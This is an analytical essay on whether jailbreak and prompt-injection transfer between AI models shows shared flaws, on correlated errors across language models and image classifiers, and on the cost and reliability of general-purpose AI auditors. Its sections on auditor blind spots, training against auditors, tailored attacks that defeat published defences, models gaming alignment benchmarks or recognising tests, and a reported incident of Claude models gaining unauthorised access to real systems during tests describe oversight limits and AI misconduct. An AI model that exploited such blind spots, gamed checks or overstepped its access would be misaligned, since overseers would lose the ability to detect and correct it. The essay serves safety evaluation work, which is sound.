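When an attack from one model works on another, it is tempting to conclude that the two models have the same flaw. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. An attack from model A works on model B more often than a suitable baseline.
2. B's general weakness does not explain the difference.
3. The attackers' common knowledge does not explain it either.

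Many transfer studies show that an attack works on several models without showing that those models share a flaw. The ring trap that beats Go programs and the attacks from the Gray Swan prompt-injection competition both transfer well, but the case for a shared flaw is much stronger in Go.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible in both cases. The Go adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, whereas without its trap it would win practically none against a strong program. In the competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, where bare injected instructions would probably have had little success.

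General weakness is harder to rule out. Suppose B fails on 60% of all jailbreak prompts. Even if its failures had nothing to do with A's, about 60% of the prompts that broke A would also break B. A better test compares two rates on B:

lift = B's failure rate on prompts that broke A / B's failure rate on prompts that did not break A

A lift of 1 means that A's failures don't help predict B's. Calculating lift requires running A's failed attacks on B as well, which the competition's organisers did not do. Dziemian and colleagues report that the competition's pool of attacks, regardless of source, succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Much of the Opus attacks' success on such models could therefore be due to the models' general weakness. That explanation is less likely for the Go programs, which beat the best human players.

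Even a high lift can come from the inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program and took a majority vote, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that independent failures can't be taken for granted. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs written separately,

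P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose θ, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 1% for nine-tenths of inputs and 50% for the rest. A program then fails 5.9% of the time, and two unrelated programs both fail on 2.5% of inputs, about seven times the 0.35% given by multiplying their overall failure rates. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 independently written versions of a program. Most failed at least occasionally, and they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict.

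To show that A and B in particular share a weakness, a study has to control for how hard each prompt is to resist, as Chang and colleagues did.

The third premise concerns where the attack came from. Attackers read the same papers and forums, and they carry prompts from one model to the next. An attack recorded as breaking A may already have worked on several other models. Its success on B is then real, but it is weak evidence of how many of A's failures B shares, because the attackers never looked for A's other failures. The best evidence would come from attackers who had seen only A and knew no public jailbreaks. The Go adversary comes close, since it learned the trap by playing against KataGo. In the competition, by contrast, participants could switch freely between models, and successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered widely usable templates.

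The competition therefore shows that many models fail on some of the same inputs, but it is weak evidence of any deeper similarity between them.

### What "the same flaw" can mean

Saying that two models share a flaw can mean that the same inputs make both fail, that both failures have the same internal cause, or that the same training practice produced both. One of these can be true without the others. For instance, several banks might use chat assistants that should not reveal a balance without the customer's password.

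- *Same inputs only.* One long message in capital letters gets the balance out of two assistants. The first learned from instruction manuals to treat capitals as orders. The second loses track of the password rule in any long message, because its developer trained it on short ones.
- *Same cause only.* Two assistants each estimate whether they are talking to a bank employee, and skip the password check if so. One responds to staff numbers and the other to managers' names, so a message that fools one never fools the other. The first picked up the habit from recorded staff chats, the second from reinforcement learning with simulated managers.
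- *Same practice only.* Two developers reward their assistants for closing conversations quickly. One assistant learns to accept passwords with a typo. The other learns to give in when a customer threatens to complain.

Fixed transfer would find only the first of these. Finding a common cause requires an experiment on the models' internals, such as switching off the employee estimate in both assistants and checking whether both start asking for passwords again. Finding a common practice requires training new assistants with and without the reward for speed.

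This distinction affects which repairs would help. A filter for long messages in capitals would protect both assistants in the first pair but none in the other pairs. Dropping the reward for speed would help both assistants in the last pair, even though testers would have seen no transfer between them.

Real models can also share a training practice but fail on somewhat different inputs. Chang and colleagues gave all 150 of their models the same safety training, yet a model's failure rates on 50 randomly chosen jailbreak prompts identified which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from 98% of the time. The safety training left gaps in every model, in a pattern that differed from run to run.

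The Go programs lose to the same strategy, perhaps because they learned by playing against themselves. Game results alone can't show whether their networks misjudge the ring for the same internal reason.

### When an attack fails to transfer

A and B may still share a flaw even if A's attack fails on B, as the assistants that respond to staff numbers and managers' names show. In a real example from Go, the fixed adversary seldom beat Leela Zero, but a person who had understood the trap could.

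Attacks can fail to transfer even between versions of the same product. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a study of an early prompt-hacking competition, reports that prompts which had broken ChatGPT worked poorly on a later version. It says OpenAI was probably working to block such prompts. Rerunning old prompts can't show whether the newer model lost the underlying weakness or only its sensitivity to those prompts.

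Random variation also makes models look less alike than they are. Chang and colleagues corrected for it with a formula from psychology:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how closely a model's failure rates in one set of samples match its rates in another. If the measured correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.71. A study with only one response per prompt will have low reliability, so noise can easily look like a difference between models.

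A new search on B would give better evidence of separate flaws if it looked for the same kind of failure but was free to use different inputs. The tester also needs to know how often such a search succeeds on models that have the flaw. Suppose B has a 50% chance of having the flaw. A failed search lowers that chance to 9% if the search finds the flaw in nine out of ten models known to have it, but only to 44% if it finds the flaw in two out of ten.

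### Wrong answers that models share

Attackers' habits can't affect studies that ask models ordinary questions and compare their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both wrong | If wrong answers were random |
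|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement between two models was about 7 percentage points higher if they shared a developer and about 8 points higher if they shared an architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. The pattern was similar when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

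Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models and a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When models were grouped by accuracy and each was compared only with models in its group from other developers, similarity rose with capability. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

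Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. This gives a low baseline for agreement, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If one of three wrong options attracted 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that erred independently would agree 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 recent models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were. Across ten benchmarks, models still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. But the baseline multiplies the two models' overall error rates, so questions that are hard for all models could account for some of the excess.

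For their main result, the researchers used a separate set of open-ended answers. They measured how alike two models' writing was by compression, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. The excess of shared wrong answers, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similar writing is a modest warning sign of shared mistakes, but the study is observational and can't show why they occur together.

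Ali (2026) is more sceptical in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. He looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what a single overall level of skill would produce. The largest effect depended on which letter marked the correct option, and it disappeared when he rotated the options on the same questions. It came mainly from one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. When he credited models only with questions they got right in all four rotations, a marginal effect remained, tied to a few models that included two pairs of near-duplicates. His test would usually have detected a second skill as important as the first, but would have detected one half as strong only about a fifth of the time, so it could have missed smaller shared gaps.

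Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often every model fails the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3%. The models never all failed the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on 10 of them.

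Some of these universal failures may be errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and the models appear to share a mistake. When dozens of models answer a multiple-choice question, at least one will usually pick the keyed option by luck, so a question with a wrong key won't show up as a universal failure. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method to flag suspicious questions and found that 81% of them were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, one of Tieman and Markou's ten benchmarks, raised models' scores on those questions by 30 to 40 points.

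Results also depend heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting events. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 other tasks, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between versions of Claude and Gemini. In the same paper, a group of other leading models had very similar errors.

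Models also share failures when they write code, which programs can check. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. Combining three programs from different models gave 43% of the reliability gain that would be possible if their failures were independent. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

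Together, these studies make it very likely that language models share some mistakes for reasons other than attackers' habits. But most of this evidence concerns knowledge and reasoning, and two models that get the same fact wrong may not be vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

### Pictures that fool many classifiers

Image classifiers provide an older example. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected ordinary photographs from the internet and discarded every one that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly. They then picked clear pictures by hand from those that remained. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, had 8,925 after the first filter and kept 80. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered pictures in 200 classes.

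DenseNet-121 labelled only about 2% of the selected pictures correctly, even though it wasn't used to select them. Ordinary classifiers score around 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes, so general weakness can't explain the failures. People labelled about 90% of the selected pictures correctly, so the pictures weren't impossible to recognise either.

Changing the training data helped little. A ResNet-50 first trained to recognise scenes scored 1.6%, and one first trained on a dataset about ten times larger scored 11.4%. Changing the architecture helped more, and the best classifier in the study scored 28.2%.

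Li, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds were an important shared cause. Accuracy rose considerably when they used object detection to reduce the background's influence, and one such system reached 54%. This is better evidence of a shared cause than transfer alone, because failures became rarer when the researchers reduced the suspected cause. It doesn't show that every network mishandled backgrounds in the same way internally.

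Most of these failures went away as models improved. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which covers 962 classifiers, reports that many of those below 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored almost zero on ImageNet-A. Above 80%, scores on ImageNet-A rose rapidly. Two models can therefore share a failure because they are similarly capable, and a better model may not have it even if nobody tried to fix it.

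### Data, distillation and diverging recipes

Shared training data may explain why language models make the same mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large text collections contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Further training removes some common misconceptions but can leave other errors in place or make them worse.

*Distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct route to shared failures. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, which may be part of why attacks transfer well within model families. Distillation also happens between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling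 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September 2026. Goel and colleagues' comparison across developers would not rule out the effects of this kind of copying.

People outside the companies can't easily tell how much distillation matters. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI sector. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement that close suggests some common origin, but we can't tell from the answers what it was.

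The best evidence that copying spreads vulnerabilities is still the experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which imitating another model's harmless answers made attacks transfer better to the imitated model. When one company distills another's model without permission, Anthropic argues, the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An attack on the original could then work on the copy because the copy inherited a flaw or because it is easier to break. Comparing the copy with unrelated models that are equally easy to break would help separate these explanations.

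If developers' training recipes diverged, fewer companies' models should share the failures that come from common practices, and attacks collected on one company's models should work less well on another's. Small differences may not have this effect, since the choice of text collection mattered little in Chang and colleagues' experiment. They also tried a second set of safety data but compared only models that shared it, so the effect of a different safety recipe remains unclear. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to the Mamba architecture may not make mistakes much more diverse either.

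If models were more varied, having one check another would be more useful. In one of Chen's tests, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. But testers would have more work, because they would have to search each model separately for failures. Some shared failures would remain however different the models were, since even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on some of the same inputs.

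## Whether general-purpose auditors are worth building

If many models share failures, one auditor could look for those failures in all of them. The case for building such a general-purpose auditor is that its developers can spread the building cost over many audits, its skill at searching carries over to new models, adapting it to each model takes little work, and people can find whatever it misses by other means.

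### One tool or many

Suppose a general auditor costs *F* to build and *a* to adapt to each model, while a separate auditor for each model costs *s*. For *n* models, the totals are

general auditor = *F* + *n* × *a*

separate auditors = *n* × *s*

The general auditor is cheaper once *n* is greater than *F* / (*s* − *a*). In an invented example, it costs $3 million to build and $20,000 to adapt, and a separate auditor costs $120,000:

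break-even *n* = 3,000,000 / (120,000 − 20,000) = 30 models

If adapting it cost $90,000 instead, the break-even point would rise to 100 models. The auditor also has to stay useful until it breaks even. An attacking model can fall behind its targets, as the two weaker Gemini attackers did against Gemini 4 Argon. At these prices, an auditor that is obsolete after 20 models never pays for itself.

The resources needed to build an auditor and adapt it vary a lot. Petri takes almost no work to adapt, though better seeds would take more. An introspection adapter takes a lot of work for each new base model but little for each further variant of that model. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as a stage of training a commercial model, which makes sense mainly for a company that will test many models with it.

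This calculation assumes that both kinds of auditor find the same failures. If separate auditors find more, the general one has an extra cost per model:

extra cost = chance of a serious failure × difference in detection rates × cost of missing it

If a model has a 10% chance of a failure, the general auditor's detection rate is 20 percentage points lower, and a missed failure costs $2 million, the expected extra cost is $40,000 per model, and the break-even point rises from 30 models to 50. If a missed failure costs $5 million, the extra cost cancels the whole saving and the general auditor never breaks even. The detection rate therefore matters much more than the price for a model that could do serious damage.

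The evidence that search skill transfers is stronger for attackers than for auditors. GPT-Red beat its untrained counterpart on new tasks with the same number of queries, but most of the extra tools in AuditBench did not help on the hardest models.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to relying on one auditor is that it can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose ten models have the same kind of failure, and an audit has a 0.2 chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten audits miss it is

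0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Somebody would almost certainly find the failure in one model and could then check the other nine. But if the auditor misses it because it never looks for that kind of failure, it will miss it in every model, and the chance stays at 0.2.

Partial sharing is almost as bad. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the misses are fully shared, and they are otherwise independent, all ten audits miss the failure about 2% of the time, roughly 200,000 times as often as fully independent audits would.

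Developers could use several auditors, but this helps only if the auditors make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this holds for judge models, which many auditors rely on to read their transcripts. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

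effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 points.

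Some of this correlation could come from pairs that are hard for every model. Kohli used human disagreement about each pair to adjust for difficulty, and this explained only a small part of the shortfall. But a pair that people find easy may still be hard for language models in general, so the adjustment could be too small.

Buying the second judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as strongly correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, whereas Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer did make a difference. Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built specifically for making judgements still tend to make mistakes in the same places. The cause is unclear,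 but it could be similar training, or unwritten conventions in the human labels that neither type had learned.

Goel and colleagues find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They warn that as models' mistakes get harder for people to spot, people will rely more on other models to check them, just as those models become more likely to have the same blind spots.

A judge is only one part of an auditor, though. Two auditors that investigate in different ways may collect different evidence, so their misses could be less correlated than those of judges that all read the same text. But if both auditors send their transcripts to the same judge, that judge can still miss a failure that both recorded.

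### What a clean result is worth

An audit's *sensitivity* is the chance that it finds a failure that is there. If it never raises false alarms, the risk that remains after a clean result is

remaining risk = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − prior × sensitivity)

where the prior is the chance of a failure before the audit. Take 100 models, ten of which have a serious hidden failure, and an auditor with 80% sensitivity. It catches eight of the ten and passes the other 92 models, two of which have the failure. The remaining risk is 2 in 92, or 2.2%. At 40% sensitivity it is 6 in 96, or 6.3%, so a clean result from the weaker audit removes only a little over a third of the original risk.

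A second clean audit, also with 80% sensitivity, would cut the risk from 2.2% to 0.4% if its misses were independent of the first audit's. If it had the same blind spots as the first, the risk would stay at 2.2%.

False alarms greatly weaken a positive result but barely affect a clean one. If the auditor with 80% sensitivity also flagged 20% of the sound models, the risk after a clean result would be 2.7%, but only 31% of the models it flagged would have the failure. Somebody has to check every alarm, and a reviewer who gets used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised about three false alarms for every two real catches.

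### Estimating sensitivity on a new model

An auditor's success rate on planted behaviours is only a proxy for its sensitivity to a new model's unknown failures. AuditBench's best tool succeeded in 58% of runs, which would imply a remaining risk of 4.5% in the example above, but the true figure for natural failures could be much higher or lower.

Another approach is to look at what earlier searches missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. An AI agent that helped identify which transcripts to include missed some. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August 2026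 while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from tests built by the same partner. Anthropic also designed the wider search after learning about them.

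Comparing the findings of two auditors gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first one's failures. If it also found half of all failures, there are about 30 in total. The two auditors have found 25 between them, so about five remain. This estimate is too low when the auditors share blind spots, because auditors that look in the same places find mostly the same failures and seem to have found nearly everything.

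Experts can disagree about an assessment's sensitivity even when they have seen much of the same evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour. The model's weeks of public use made METR more confident that the risk was low, but such evidence is not available before a release.

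### Can a general tool tailor itself?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides the best evidence for tailored testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in earlier evaluations, which usually used fixed sets of old attacks or general-purpose searches with little computing power. The researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, two defences that put more emphasis on the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the tailored attacks succeeded against them over 95% of the time.

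A tester who ran only the fixed attacks would have badly misjudged these defences. But a person doesn't always have to tailor the attacks. Against one defence, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked. When the researchers gave the search the defence's design and code, a language model inside it soon found a way to exploit them, and the success rate rose to 95%. Most of the success therefore came from a general search that adjusted to the target's responses, and the rest from information that a tester can easily supply. The agents in *Claudini* went further and wrote new attack algorithms.

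People still did some of the tailoring. Nasr and colleagues chose which attack to use on each defence and checked every success by hand to rule out attacks that had only exploited the scoring. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, using a selected set of scenarios and defences. In every case, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. That comparison favours people because it combines the results of a large group and compares them with those of one search. It also dates from 2025, before attackers such as GPT-Red.

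The argument that tailoring can be automated is weaker for auditing. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no score measuring its progress, so it may be unable to identify which adjustments would help.

### Training on what the auditor finds

Developers want to fix the failures an auditor reports. If they then use the same auditor to check the result, its assessment is much less informative.

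In the same set of 100 models, ten have the failure and the auditor finds eight of them. The developers train those eight to behave better. The training removes the failure in four models, but only teaches the other four to behave well in the kinds of situation that the auditor creates. The auditor now passes all 100 models, although six still have the failure: the four it no longer detects and the two it never found. Someone who assumed that the auditor still had 80% sensitivity would estimate that about 2% of the models have the failure, when 6% do.

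These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Three of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested involved training models on known attacks, and tailored attacks succeeded against them 96% to 100% of the time. They warn developers against treating automated attacks as a target for defences. They also note that image classifiers became more robust when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack included. This gives some reason to expect more from self-play like GPT-Red's than from training on a fixed collection of attacks.

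The same uncertainty affects companies' published safety scores. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to game alignment benchmarks.

Developers can reduce the problem by keeping one auditor out of training and using it only for the final check. But then they can't freely learn from its findings, because once they use its reports to fix a model, it is no longer a fully independent test of that model. A company that wants both training data and a trustworthy final test therefore has to pay for at least two auditors, and they need to work differently enough that training against the first doesn't make both ineffective.

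### How much current methods can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models probably can't do much without being noticed. If they could, a lack of observed misbehaviour would be weak evidence that they were safe. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

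In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

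The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their judgement also covers Anthropic's whole case for safety, of which automated auditing is only one part.

Even so, it is a useful judgement of how much a clean audit can currently show. The reviewers' confidence came mostly from a low prior, and much less from the sensitivity of the tests. That prior will rise as models become more capable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*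 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If limited capability stops being a good reason for confidence, much more of that confidence will have to come from audits.

### Dividing the effort

A developer with a fixed budget could put all of it into one general auditor, split it among several auditors built in different ways, or build a slightly weaker general auditor and pay human specialists to search for what it misses. The table shows the risk that remains after a clean result under each option, using invented sensitivities and assuming a 10% prior and no false alarms.

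| Use of the budget | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| One general auditor (80% sensitivity) | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Three different auditors (60% each) | 0.7% if misses are independent | 4.3% if misses are fully shared |
| General auditor (70%) plus specialists | 1.6% if specialists find half of what it misses | 2.9% if they find a tenth |

Three auditors can do much better or much worse than one, depending on how often they miss the same failures. If their misses were as correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges (0.39), the remaining risk would be about 2.1%, practically the same as for the single auditor. This estimate treats misses as fully shared 39% of the time and independent otherwise. Auditors may be less alike than judges, but a developer who simply runs the same kind of agent on three companies' models shouldn't expect much benefit.

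Some evidence suggests that different tools can find different problems. On AuditBench, Petri's summaries made the agent worse overall but better at finding excessive deference to users. Such a tool could be useful alongside the default agent even if it would be a poor replacement for it.

Specialists also seem to help. In the test with three saboteurs, a human researcher used the automated auditor's evidence to identify two that the auditor had missed. This suggests that people may be most useful for reading the auditor's results. They can also look where the auditor wasn't told to look, if they have enough access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do. The October misalignment review was done without that access.

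Human specialists are expensive, however, and can't read millions of transcripts. Their advantage may also shrink as automated auditors improve. The general auditor with specialists beats the single auditor in the table only if the specialists find at least a third of what the general auditor misses. Before dividing the budget, developers can measure this by testing specialists and alternative auditors only on the planted behaviours that the general auditor missed.
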